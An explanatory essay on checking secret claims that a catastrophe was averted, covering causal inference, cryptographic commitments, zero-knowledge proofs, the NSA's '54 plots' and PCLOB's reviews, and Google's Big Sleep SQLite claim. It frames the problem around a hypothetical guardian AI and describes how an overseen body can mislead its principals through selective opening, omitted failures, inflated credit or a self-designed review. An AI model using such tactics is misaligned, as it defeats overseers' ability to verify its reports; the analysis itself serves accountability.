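# Verifying hidden security successes without revealing hazardous details

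## What must be checked in a claim that a catastrophe was averted

Verifying a hidden security success means checking whether somebody really prevented a disaster when the evidence is too dangerous to publish. The problem arises wherever a body works in secret for people who have a right to hold it to account. Intelligence agencies are the familiar case, but software companies that hunt for flaws in widely used programs and firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA also face it. The problem would be severe for a guardian AI, a hypothetical and very capable AI system that people have entrusted with preventing catastrophes, because some of its work would happen where no human was looking. The people or institutions such a body acts for are its principals. They may be a parliament, a court or a company's board, and in the end they usually include the public. Principals want to know whether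 the protection works, but the protector may reply, quite possibly in good faith, that a full answer would help the next attacker.

Security agencies routinely claim to have averted attacks. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said in an October 2025 speech that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020. The Hull & Humber Chamber (2025), a regional business association, reprinted the speech. Such claims are harder to check when the plot doesn't end in open court, where the evidence would come out. Suppose an agency announces that in March it stopped a group from releasing poison gas in a city's underground railway, and that thousands would have died. It cannot say how it found the group, because anyone who learned the method would know how to avoid it.

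An averted-catastrophe claim is a statement that a disaster would have happened and that a named action stopped it. Which parts of such a claim could the agency's principals check?

### Why checking and secrecy collide

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) defines a verification dilemma as a costly choice between giving up something that depends on proving a fact and exposing sensitive information to prove it. The paper's commercial example goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who noticed in 1962 that buyers can't judge the worth of unprotected information until they see it, but once they have seen it, the seller has nothing left to sell. TargetSmart, a data company working for Democratic campaigns in the United States, alleged in a 2018 lawsuit that it had opened its code and client details to a prospective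 investor that turned out to represent its chief competitor.

For public bodies, the risk of disclosure is different: it can help people evade their checks. The US Federal Reserve keeps the models in its bank stress tests secret because, as a senior official argued, banks that knew them would find it easier to get round them. The same reasoning covers the rules by which a tax authority picks returns to audit. Bamberger and colleagues call this the anti-circumvention rationale. The railway claim rests on it too, but the case file presumably also describes how to make the gas, which is a second hazard. A detection method stops being worth hiding once attackers have worked it out, whereas a recipe for a weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

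The law gives firms some protection against leaks, because they can sue for damages. Bamberger and colleagues consider this a weak remedy even for firms, because it comes after the harm and only if someone detects the breach. Damages would not remedy the leak of a weapon recipe.

### Five claims in one

A minister who says "I believe the agency" treats the railway claim as a single statement. It contains at least five:

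1. The threat was real.
2. Harm would have followed without action.
3. The action deserves the credit.
4. The record is complete.
5. The secrecy is needed.

Any one of these can be false while the other four are true, though it takes some ingenuity to construct a case that separates the threat from the harm. Suppose the men in the raided flat had no plan to attack anybody, but were storing stolen industrial chemicals for resale, so badly that gas would have filled the building and the station underneath within the week. The raid would then have saved lives even though there was no plot.

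The opposite failure is probably more common. The plotters and their hatred were real, but the recipe they had downloaded doesn't work. The arrests ended a real conspiracy, but nobody would have died without them.

Credit can go to the wrong party when several people were in a position to stop the same attack. Suppose a station cleaner finds a gas canister and phones the police. An agency's secret interception programme happened to have the group's names on a list of several thousand, so the agency credits the programme with the success. The danger was real, because the gas would have spread if nobody had acted, but the programme didn't prevent it. Critics challenged the US National Security Agency on this point after it said in 2013 that its surveillance had helped to thwart 54 plots.

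An accurate record can still mislead by what it leaves out. For example, an agency might truthfully report an attack it stopped in March and omit one it missed in June. Emphasis can also mislead, even when nothing is left out. In November 2022 McCallum reported that MI5 had disrupted eight late-stage plots since July 2021. *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that three terrorist attacks in the same period got only a brief mention. Eight successes out of eight would give a rather different picture of the service from eight out of eleven, although this count is crude because the attacks may not all have passed through a comparable "late stage".

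The choice of starting date also matters. In October 2024 McCallum put the total at 43 disrupted plots since 2017, according to ABC News' *MI5 spy chief says Russia and Iran are behind a 'staggering' rise*. A year later he gave a total of 19 since the start of 2020. If both totals count the same sort of plot, at least 24 of the 43 were disrupted from 2017 to 2019, or at least eight a year, compared with just over three a year since. The totals are compatible with a fall in the number of plots, with MI5 catching more of them before they reached the late stage, and with a change in how it counted.

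The need for secrecy must also be checked, because the agency might have found its gas plotters by a technique that any textbook describes and classified it out of habit. Bamberger and colleagues give a real case of needless secrecy. In 2011 New York City's medical examiner began using the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, in criminal cases. The office refused to let defence lawyers see the code, claiming it was proprietary. In 2016 a federal judge found no legitimate proprietary interest and ordered the office to hand over the code under a protective order. A defence expert then found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances without alerting the user. He concluded that the office must have added it after the validation studies the courts had relied on.

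How often does this happen? The New York case can't tell us. Courts generally defer when a government pleads security, as Bamberger and colleagues note, so there are few examples of a forced disclosure that exposed a flaw, and the ones that exist are a sample of the secrets that somebody managed to open. There is some evidence on the other side. US prosecutors have at times dropped criminal charges rather than reveal an investigative technique, and that is a price they would hardly pay for a secret they thought worthless. (It may be a secret worth keeping because the technique is feeble, of course.)

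### The outcome nobody sees

The claim that harm would have followed is the hardest of the five parts to check because it concerns something that did not happen, and even full access to the file does not remove that difficulty. Most of the five parts concern actual events, such as whether investigators seized a canister or whether the programme flagged the group before the cleaner phoned.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the problem its standard form. Take a unit $u$, which could be a patient or a school class and is here the city in March. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the outcome if the unit receives a treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome if it receives the alternative $c$. The causal effect of the treatment is the difference $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. Holland's "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" is that nobody can observe both values on the same unit. If $Y$ counts deaths,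 $t$ is the raid and $c$ is no raid, then

$$\text{harm averted} = Y_c(u) - Y_t(u),$$

the same difference with its sign turned round. The city observed $Y_t(u) = 0$. "Thousands would have died" is a statement about $Y_c(u)$, and there is no observation of it anywhere, in the agency's safe or outside it.

Holland describes two ways round the problem, each of which relies on an assumption. The one he calls the scientific solution assumes that things stay the same from one occasion to another. When somebody flicks a switch and the light comes on, everyone agrees that the flick caused it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. In the railway case, chemists could rebuild the device and measure what comes out, on the fairly safe assumption that the copy behaves like the original. To conclude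 that thousands would have died, they would also have to assume that the group would have carried the device to the station and set it off, which laboratory tests can't show.

The statistical solution compares units that got the treatment with units that did not, and estimates an average effect, $T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, rather than the effect in a single case. For terrorist plots, the comparison group would be those that nobody interrupted. If six of twenty such plots had killed someone, for example, the claim that "harm would have followed" should be changed to "harm would have followed with a probability of about 30%".

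That comparison overestimates the lives saved, for two reasons. The plots that an agency misses are likely to be the more competent ones, and plots that fizzle out unnoticed never enter the record. The known uninterrupted plots are therefore deadlier than the interrupted ones would have been. The comparison also needs an honest list of the agency's failures, so nobody can judge the harm without first settling whether the record is complete. For a civilisation-scale catastrophe, there are no other cases to compare with. Both solutions depend on assumptions that nobody can test, as Holland concludes, although the assumptions are at least familiar for common, small harms.

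### Twenty quiet years

Principals who can't assess individual cases tend to rely on the overall record instead. If twenty years have passed under the guardian without a catastrophe, they conclude that it must be doing something right. The strength of this argument is easy to work out.

Suppose that without a guardian, the chance of a catastrophe is $p$ each year, independently of other years. Twenty years without a catastrophe then have probability $(1-p)^{20}$ under a useless guardian and 1 under a perfect one. The ratio of the second probability to the first measures how strongly that record favours the perfect guardian over the useless one.

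| Yearly risk without a guardian | Chance that a useless guardian sees 20 quiet years | How strongly the quiet favours a perfect guardian | Quiet years needed to favour it 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.8 to 1 | about 60 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 1.2 to 1 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 1.02 to 1 | about 3,000 |

Even if the annual risk of catastrophe is 5%, which is alarmingly high, a guardian that does nothing has a better than one-in-three chance of going twenty years without one. If the annual risk is 0.1%, that chance is about 98%.

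In practice the problem is worse, because the principals don't know $p$ either, and much of what they know about the threat may come from the guardian. Suppose they start by giving equal weight to three possibilities: a 5% annual risk with a perfect guardian, a 5% annual risk with a useless guardian, and a 0.1% annual risk with a useless guardian. After twenty years without a catastrophe, the weights are about 43%, 15% and 42% by Bayes' rule. The principals now have some reason to doubt that the threat is large and the guardian useless. But they can barely distinguish an effective guardian from a tiny threat, since the weights on those two possibilities differ by only about one percentage point.

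Calm is also weak evidence of how competent a guardian is. If the chance of a catastrophe without a guardian is 5% a year, a guardian that stops half of all catastrophes would still see twenty quiet years about 60% of the time. This model is too simple, because real risks change over the years and a near miss that everyone saw would be informative, but these complications don't make the argument from calm sound. To learn more, principals need evidence about particular events, which the guardian says it must keep secret.

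### Tools for checking part of a secret

The oldest tool is a trusted reviewer, such as a judge or a cleared committee, who reads the whole file and tells everyone else whether the claim holds up. How useful the review is depends on how much the reviewer saw and whether the public trusts the reviewer. The other tools reduce this dependence on the reviewer or shift it elsewhere.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden message, so that its author can reveal it later but can't change it. Bamberger and colleagues compare it to a locked box. The author locks a paper in the box and hands it over but keeps the key, so the recipient can't read the paper and the author can't swap it. The published value is often a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. An agency that commits to its case file on the day of a raid can't rewrite the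 story two years later to fit what the public has learned since. But it could have written a false story that day. It could also commit to a hundred files and later reveal only the five that make it look good, which is called selective opening.

Escrow means depositing the full evidence with a custodian who releases it only under stated conditions, such as a date or a court order. Without escrow, an agency that has made a commitment could still lose the file, but escrow adds another place from which the recipe for the gas could leak.

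A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a precisely stated claim is true without revealing anything else about the secret behind it. Cryptographers introduced the idea in 1985. Bamberger and colleagues illustrate it with a man who claims he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. Out of his sight, a friend pulls off a handful and asks him how many she is holding. He looks at the tree again and subtracts the new count from the old one to get the answer. If he is right, she has good reason to believe him, but she still doesn't know how many needles are on the tree.

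Two limits restrict what zero-knowledge proofs can do for the railway claim. First, somebody has to turn the claim into a check that a computer program can run on a digital file. A program can check "the file contains a message dated before 1 March" but not "they would have gone through with it". Second, as Bamberger and colleagues repeatedly stress, the mathematics does not show that the hidden file has anything to do with the real case. An agency with a forged file could prove true statements about the forgery. Assurance that the file relates to the case has to come from outside, for example from an auditor or the threat of a perjury charge.

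A planted test is a harmless imitation of a threat that principals send without warning to measure how often a defence catches it. This partly solves the problem of the unseen outcome, because the testers know there was something to catch. However, it measures only the detection rate for imitations. It doesn't show whether there are real attackers or how closely they resemble the test.

### Structured transparency

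These tools do different jobs, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a scheme for seeing which job a given arrangement leaves undone. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. An everyday example from the paper is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets a guard learn that a bag is safe without learning what else is in it.

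Trask and colleagues argue that, without special tools, three obstacles stand in the way. Whoever receives a copy of some information can use it as they please (the copy problem). A single fact is often unconvincing without the sensitive material around it (the bundling problem). A bar would not accept a birth date cut out of a driving licence as proof of age, and the date on which the agency spotted the gas plotters would persuade nobody without the intercepts. Handing everything to an overseer solves both problems, but somebody must then watch the overseer, who is even better informed (the recursive oversight problem).

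They divide the task into five components and illustrate each with the example of a mailed letter. Input privacy, like the envelope, lets others process information without reading it. In the railway case, software could compare the agency's file with the transport authority's security logs and report whether the dates and places agree, without either side seeing the other's records.

Output privacy means that people who receive the answer can't work backwards from it to the secret. This is harder for the agency than for someone writing a letter, who can leave the sensitive things out. If a review panel announces that the first alarm came nineteen days before the planned attack, a careful reader may be able to guess which purchase or phone call set it off. A plain "yes, the agency knew beforehand" reveals much less. Trask and colleagues point to differential privacy, a technique that strictly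 limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one record. That works well for a thousand records, but a single plot can't be concealed among others, so the panel would have to give only a few, coarse answers.

Input verification assures the reader that information comes from its stated source, as a signature does at the foot of a letter. A police laboratory could digitally sign its copy of the seized phones' data on the day of the raid, so that a later reviewer would know that the agency had not edited it. The reviewer would still have to trust the laboratory. *Structured Transparency Continued*, a plain-language guide from OpenMined, which develops such tools, acknowledges that trust can't be created from nothing, though a small amount can be made to accomplish a lot.

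Output verification checks how information was processed rather than where it came from, as a tax auditor does with a company's accounts. Here it would assure the public that the panel's "yes" came from running the agreed test on the whole file, not on a summary the agency had prepared for the purpose. Ordinarily the auditor must see everything to give that assurance. Trask and colleagues expect cryptographic tools to change this by letting an outsider confirm that a test ran correctly on data the outsider never saw. In 2020 they conceded that general-purpose software for the privacy side of this was still missing.

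That leaves flow governance, which concerns who can change the rules. In the letter example, a safe provides it, because only the recipient knows the combination. OpenMined describes arrangements in which several parties each hold a share of a key, and either all of them or some agreed number must consent before anyone can open the file or run a new test on it. The choice between the two is crucial for the railway claim. If everyone must consent, the agency can block any question whose answer would embarrass it. If a majority is enough, the agency has to accept the risk that the others will vote to release the recipe for the gas.

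Trask and colleagues believe their tools loosen the trade-off between using information and protecting it, and for some parts of the railway claim they are probably right. Signed evidence and a verified test could do much to show that the plot was real and that the agency's programme flagged it before the cleaner phoned. But they also say that the tools serve whatever purpose the designer chooses, and that anyone describing an ideal flow of information must always ask "ideal for whom?" An agency that designs its own review could satisfy all five components and have the panel confirm, beyond reasonable doubt, that it knew of the group before the day of the attack. The panel can determine whether the device would have worked only if someone outside the agency has the power to add that question to the list.

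## The NSA's 54 thwarted plots and the reviewers who read the secret list

The best-documented attempt to check a claim of hidden security successes followed Edward Snowden's leak of documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), where he was a contractor. The *Guardian* published its first story based on the documents on 5 June 2013, and within days the public knew about two surveillance programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), it collected the contents of calls and emails of individually targeted foreigners outside the United States. Officials defended the two programmes by saying that both had helped to stop attacks.

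### How "threats" became "attacks thwarted"

The claim was fairly cautious at first. In Berlin that June, President Obama said that the information had averted "at least 50 threats". General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a House committee on 18 June that it had supplied critical leads to help prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events" in over 20 countries. A week later he put the number at exactly 54 cases, and said that the programmes had contributed to the government's understanding in these cases and "in many cases" had helped to disrupt plots.

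ProPublica (2013), a non-profit newsroom, traced how officials and members of Congress went on to describe the number. At a security conference in Las Vegas in July, Alexander divided the 54 into 42 plots and 12 cases of "material support", such as sending money to a terrorist group, but a slide in the accompanying presentation read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that the two programmes had 54 times "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks". By August another congressman, James Lankford, was telling a town hall meeting that the phone-records programme had interrupted 54 plots "here in the United States". Two months earlier, the figure had referred to potential events in twenty countries and had been credited to both programmes.

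The NSA had given Congress the full list, which remained classified. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, read it and asked Alexander at a hearing in October whether he would agree that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States. Alexander said yes, and Leahy added that they weren't all thwarted either.

That exchange corrected the public record without revealing anything an attacker could use. At least 41 of the 54 plots that Lankford had described as American were not. But the correction depended on one senator's persistence. Members of the House Intelligence Committee repeated the inflated version, and a spokeswoman for one of them said he had relied on information the NSA gave the committee on 1 August. People entitled to see a secret file may still rely on the agency's summary of it.

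The NSA publicly identified only four of the 54 cases, which journalists could check against court records and their own reporting. ProPublica found objections to all four. Najibullah Zazi did plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009, but the Associated Press concluded that the FBI could have used older powers to monitor the al-Qaeda email account that exposed him. David Headley, who had helped to plan the 2008 Mumbai attack, was plotting against a Danish newspaper when British intelligence, rather than the NSA, alerted the authorities to him. The third case concerned "nascent plotting" to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. One of the men involved reportedly compiled a short report with the sort of information found in tourist brochures, and his contact in Yemen tore it up. In the fourth case, Basaaly Moalin of San Diego had sent $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The first two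 objections concern who deserves the credit, and the third concerns whether the plot would have caused any harm.

### Twelve cases, tested one at a time

A week after the first Snowden story, thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to investigate. PCLOB is a five-member executive-branch agency that the law requires to be bipartisan. According to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), Board members received classified briefings from the NSA, FBI and CIA, watched a demonstration of the phone programme, and read secret court opinions and inspectors' reports. The agencies also answered follow-up questions.

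Of the 54 cases, 12 had involved the phone records. The Board was testing the NSA's claim that the phone records programme had advantages over an ordinary investigation in speed, breadth and historical depth. The NSA stored nearly everyone's call records for five years. Once it had reasonable suspicion about a number, its analysts could immediately retrieve that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. Without the programme, investigators would have had to send a demand to each phone company. The reply might take days, would usually list only direct contacts and might go back no further than eighteen months.

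For each case, the Board asked what the phone records had accomplished and whether investigators could have got similar results with more targeted requests. This is a more manageable question than whether people would otherwise have died. No file records what an interrupted plot would have led to, but a file can show when the FBI learned of a phone number and from whom. The Board sorted the results into seven overlapping kinds of success:

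| What the phone records might achieve | Cases, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Show that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Add or confirm details about known suspects | 7 |
| Help to rank urgent leads quickly | 4 |
| Identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Reveal that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Discover a plot | 0 |
| Disrupt a plot | 0 |

The Zazi case shows how the test worked. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody in the United States emailed him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI traced the emails to Zazi, near Denver, and followed him as he drove to New York. There an imam whom agents had interviewed told Zazi about their questions, and he abandoned the plan and flew home. The NSA had discovered the plot through email monitoring, and the only concrete thing the phone records added was a number belonging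 to an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew of his connection to the plot and didn't arrest him until the following January, so the programme's speed made no apparent difference.

From the information it had received, the Board could not find one case of a threat to the United States where the phone records had "made a concrete difference" to how a counterterrorism investigation turned out.

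The agencies put these twelve cases forward themselves and had every reason to present their best ones. This strengthens the Board's negative finding, because if the best cases fail the test, the rest are unlikely to pass it. If the Board had praised the programme, the agencies' choice of cases would have been a serious weakness, because anybody can look good in examples they pick themselves.

The public still has to take most of this on trust. The Board described four cases, the same four that officials had already discussed, and summarized the other eight in two paragraphs without names. In one of the four, the Stock Exchange case, the Board wrote that all the men were convicted for their roles in the plot. But ProPublica had reported three months earlier that nobody had been charged over the plot and that the central figure had pleaded guilty to bank fraud, money laundering and conspiring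 to support al-Qaeda. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding about phone records, but outsiders could notice it only because that part of the story was public.

### The programme contributed, but was it needed?

The one success in the table's fourth row is the Moalin case. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a Somali phone number associated with al-Shabaab was indirectly connected to an unknown number in San Diego. The FBI noticed that the San Diego number also came up in its open investigations, and identified the user as Moalin. It had investigated him some years earlier and dropped the case for lack of information, and it now reopened it. In 2013 he and three other men were convicted of funding al-Shabaab.

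The phone records contributed, and PCLOB called the NSA's report the catalyst for the investigation. Whether they were needed depends on what the FBI would have done without them. The Board gave two reasons to doubt that they were. Agents might well have noticed that several of their open investigations shared a number. The NSA was also already tracking the Somali number, so it may not have needed everybody's records to find out who was in touch with it. Because the link was indirect, investigators would also have had to request the records of intermediate contacts, and the Board conceded that conventional techniques might have been slower or less likely to succeed. It concluded only that the need for bulk collection was "not clear".

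The case also shows that a claimed success may not have prevented the kind of catastrophe people imagine. Prosecutors did not accuse Moalin of planning an attack. Cutting off money to a violent group is worth doing, as the Board said, but this was the strongest success in the programme's seven-year history.

Three judges of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit also read the classified record, in *United States v. Moalin* (2020). They upheld the convictions and found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. If officials' public statements had given a contrary impression, the judges wrote, that impression was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record". This suggests that officials had made even their best example sound better than it was, though it doesn't prove that the tip was worthless, because the judges were ruling on the evidence in court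 rather than on what had prompted the FBI to look.

### Why Section 702 passed

In July 2014 the same five members judged the other programme favourably. In PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), they counted about thirty cases in which the programme had first revealed unknown terrorists or plots, and about twenty in which it had supported an existing investigation. The law firm Hunton's summary, *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA's Non-U.S. Surveillance Program Lawful*, quotes their conclusion that the information had been "valuable and effective in protecting the nation's security".

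The evidence partly explains the difference. In the Zazi and Stock Exchange cases, the first lead came from monitoring particular people abroad, and the phone records later confirmed what the FBI knew. The legal position also differed, since the Board thought the phone programme lacked a proper basis in the statute, whereas Congress had openly debated Section 702.

The Board also judged the two programmes by different standards. It held that a programme touching nearly every American had to offer something that less intrusive methods could not. It did not regard Section 702 as bulk collection, because analysts choose each target. That distinction is defensible, but it means the two verdicts can't be compared directly. The Associated Press had applied the stricter test to Zazi and thought that older powers would have been enough. An agency can ask a court for an order to watch one known email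 account, but doing this for many thousands of accounts soon becomes impractical. The case for needing Section 702 is therefore probably stronger for the programme as a whole than for any one plot.

Two other reviews reached similar conclusions about the phone records using different methods. Obama had appointed five advisers, one of them a former acting director of the CIA, as the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), also drew on classified information and concluded that the phone records were "not essential to preventing attacks" and that the government could have obtained what it needed in time with conventional orders. The advisers found that surveillance under Section 702 had contributed in some degree to all but one of the 54 cases, though they could not say precisely how many would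 have turned out differently without it.

Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014), in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, had no secret files. Working for New America, a Washington think tank, they started with terrorism cases rather than a list of successes. They used court records and press reports to try to establish what had prompted the investigations of 225 people recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups and charged with terrorism by the United States since September 2001. The phone programme had played an identifiable part in at most 1.8% of the cases, or about four people, and Section 702 in 4.4%. More traditional methods, such as informants and tips from the community, had started most of the investigations.

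The agencies didn't choose this sample, so it avoids the selection problem, but it has gaps. The public record didn't show how the investigations of 62 of the 225 people had begun, and it is presumably more likely to omit a secret source than a tip from a relative. The sample also leaves out plots abroad, which made up most of the 54. The figure for Section 702 could therefore be much too low. The figure for the phone records deserves more confidence, since reviewers who had read the secret files agreed with it.

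### The cumulative defence

The agencies objected to counting thwarted plots, arguing that analysts combine information from many sources, so a single source is rarely essential to stopping a plot. PCLOB accepted this argument and said that a tool could make the country materially safer without ever providing the essential information.

The reply exposes a weakness in the Board's method. Suppose the FBI gets an accomplice's phone number from three separate sources, the NSA, a demand to the phone company and an informant. A case-by-case test would find that none of the three was needed, because the FBI would still have the number from the other two. Yet if all three disappeared, the FBI might miss the accomplice. Seven of the twelve cases were roughly like this, with phone records adding to or confirming details about people the government already knew. Confirmation can also matter if it helps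 an overstretched office decide which lead to pursue first.

Redundancy, though, is a reason to keep some of the sources, not any particular one. If a demand for one person's records produces the same phone number as a database of everyone's records, the demand is the obvious one to keep because it is less intrusive. The Board took this view, but not unanimously. Elisebeth Collins Cook, one of two dissenting members, had access to the same secrets as the majority but disagreed with "the board's analysis of the efficacy of the program", the news site Rappler reported. Reading the file had narrowed the dispute to how much weight corroboration deserves, which the members couldn't settle by reading more files.

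Some officials also argued that the programme was like a burglar alarm, worth having even if nobody had yet broken in. But the Board pointed out that it gave no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square. Without real plots to test the programme against, the officials' argument would have been hard to refute, for the same reason that twenty quiet years provide little evidence about a guardian. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

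### What a cleared reviewer needs

In 2014 the public benefited from the work of reviewers it could not supervise, but only because several conditions held. The reviewers needed access, which they say the agencies gave them in full. The board also needed members, and PCLOB had none from January 2008 until August 2012, while the phone programme was running. Its chairman, the only full-time member, took office a week before the first Snowden story. By then the part-time members had made surveillance under the law containing Section 702 a priority. Without the leak, they might not have examined the phone records for years.

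A reviewer's competence is harder to judge from outside. A reviewer who says that the FBI "may well have" found Moalin anyway must know how the FBI works, and much of that knowledge comes from the FBI. The Board heard from technologists, former judges and critics of the programme, who could suggest alternatives that the agencies had no reason to mention. The Board also offered an alternative in the agencies' favourite hypothetical case. Officials had argued that the phone programme could have located Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of September 2001, who had called a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The Board replied that the NSA had the safe house's number and could have asked the phone companies who was calling it.

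Reviewers who read secret evidence can act as a check on an agency only if they are free to say what they found. The Board's statute requires it to work in public where possible. The Board showed the agencies its draft account of the programme's effectiveness so that they could correct factual errors, but it did not show them its conclusions. The agencies also reviewed the report for classified material, and the Board says that none of the resulting changes affected its analysis. Leahy was less free to speak, because he could contradict the number in public but could not publish the list behind it.

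Independence was the most fragile of these conditions. Board members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed all three Democrats, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025). That left only Beth Williams, a Republican. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the Board can't open or close projects without a quorum, but its staff can continue those it has already approved.

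A federal district court ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate the members, but the government appealed. By April 2026, according to the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), the appeals court had postponed the case until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerns the president's power to remove members of independent agencies. In June, Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026) still described the Board as in limbo. The Board had also been short of members in 2017, when it hurried to finish several classified reports before it lost its quorum, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), but its members had not previously had to wonder whether the president would dismiss them.

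### One member and a renewal vote

On 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, the Board's staff published a new assessment under Williams. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) concludes that the country is safer with the programme than without it. Its first footnote says that the Board had a quorum when it approved the project in December 2024, but that no Board with a quorum has voted on the result. Williams had insisted the previous year that the Board was "open for business", according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. The Cato Institute's critic called the report a solo publication, while Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) attributed the report's figures to "an independent and bipartisan agency".

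The Board had already reached the favourable conclusion in its 2023 report, which the staff could cite. Their evidence, however, is of a weaker kind than that in the 2014 telephone report. Much of it consists of short accounts of successes, such as one in which Section 702 information helped to thwart an ISIS-inspired attack on a "high-profile concert" in Europe. The footnotes to that example and several others cite "vignettes" that the Director of National Intelligence's office supplied in February 2026. In 2014 the Board examined the agencies' chosen examples to see whether investigators could have managed without the programme. The public version of the 2026 assessment asserts that the programme provided "unique value" in some operations, but it does not make that comparison for any of its published examples. Members of Congress received a classified version that contains more.

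Information from Section 702 appeared in 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025, up from 59% the year before. These statistics show that analysts use the programme a great deal, but not how many articles would have reached a different conclusion without it. The 54 cases left a similar gap, because they were first described only as cases that surveillance had "contributed to". The CIA's director made a stronger claim when he testified that the programme was responsible for 70% of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons. The staff repeated his figure without explaining how the agency had calculated it.

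By this time few people in Congress disputed that Section 702 was useful. The argument was mostly about whether agents should need a court's permission to search the collected messages for a particular American, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reported. Congress did not resolve it, and the law expired in June. In principle, a lapse could have provided the missing comparison, a period without the programme. But existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that there had been no substantial decline in the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

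Supporters of renewal also relied on evidence that abuses had stopped. PCLOB's staff reported that the FBI's searches for Americans had fallen from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, that 98.5% had complied with the rules in the first months after a 2024 reform, and that each search now gets three reviews. These figures are reliable only if every search is logged. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* recounts an undisclosed ruling, reported in the press in 2026, in which the court that supervises the programme criticised agencies for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without recording this as a search. The staff had examined the FBI's earlier use of one such filter and thought the privacy risk minimal, because the results mostly overlapped with those of the preceding search. They may be right about privacy, but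 if agents didn't log these searches, none of the three reviews would have caught them, and nobody can say how much of the reported fall was real.

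## Software flaws found by AI: Google's foiled attack and Anthropic's sealed ledger

An intelligence agency may have to keep a case file secret for decades, but whoever finds a software flaw can usually publish the evidence much sooner, because the flaw stops being dangerous once users have installed a fix. Claims of hidden success should therefore be easier to check in software security than in surveillance, provided the finder can show that it recorded the evidence before the fix came out and hasn't changed it since.

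### Google's foiled attack on SQLite

SQLite is an open-source database program that runs inside many other products. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI system that searches software for unknown flaws, had stopped an attack on SQLite before the attack began. Google's DeepMind laboratory built Big Sleep with Project Zero, the company's team that looks for software flaws. In the blog post *A summer of security*, Google's president of global affairs described a critical flaw "known only to threat actors" and wrote that Google had predicted its imminent use and had managed to "cut it off beforehand" (Walker, 2025). He believed that no AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt before.

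Outsiders could check part of this. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-6965 in the public catalogue of known software flaws. If a database query contained more "aggregate terms" than there were columns to hold them, SQLite would corrupt its own memory. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, the fix came out in late June with version 3.50.2. Because SQLite's code is public, anyone can compare that version with earlier ones to see what the developers changed.

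But Google's account is the only evidence that attackers knew about the flaw, since nothing in the code shows it. A Google spokesperson told The Record, for *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that the company's threat intelligence group had found "artifacts", or traces, of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw. The group couldn't tell which flaw it was, so it passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Google declined to say who the attackers were or what the clues were, and it also refused SecurityWeek's request for technical details.

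Google had signs that somebody was about to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, but even a reader who trusts the company might ask how it knew that Big Sleep had found the same flaw. Big Sleep had already found a different one in SQLite the previous autumn, so there was more than one to find. The match may be convincing if the clues pointed to a particular operation inside the program, but if they pointed only to SQLite, Big Sleep may have found another flaw and left the attackers able to use theirs.

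No attack on SQLite became public. SecurityWeek noted that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no SQLite flaw in its catalogue of flaws attackers are known to have used, although that catalogue is incomplete. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence for the same reason that years without incidents are.

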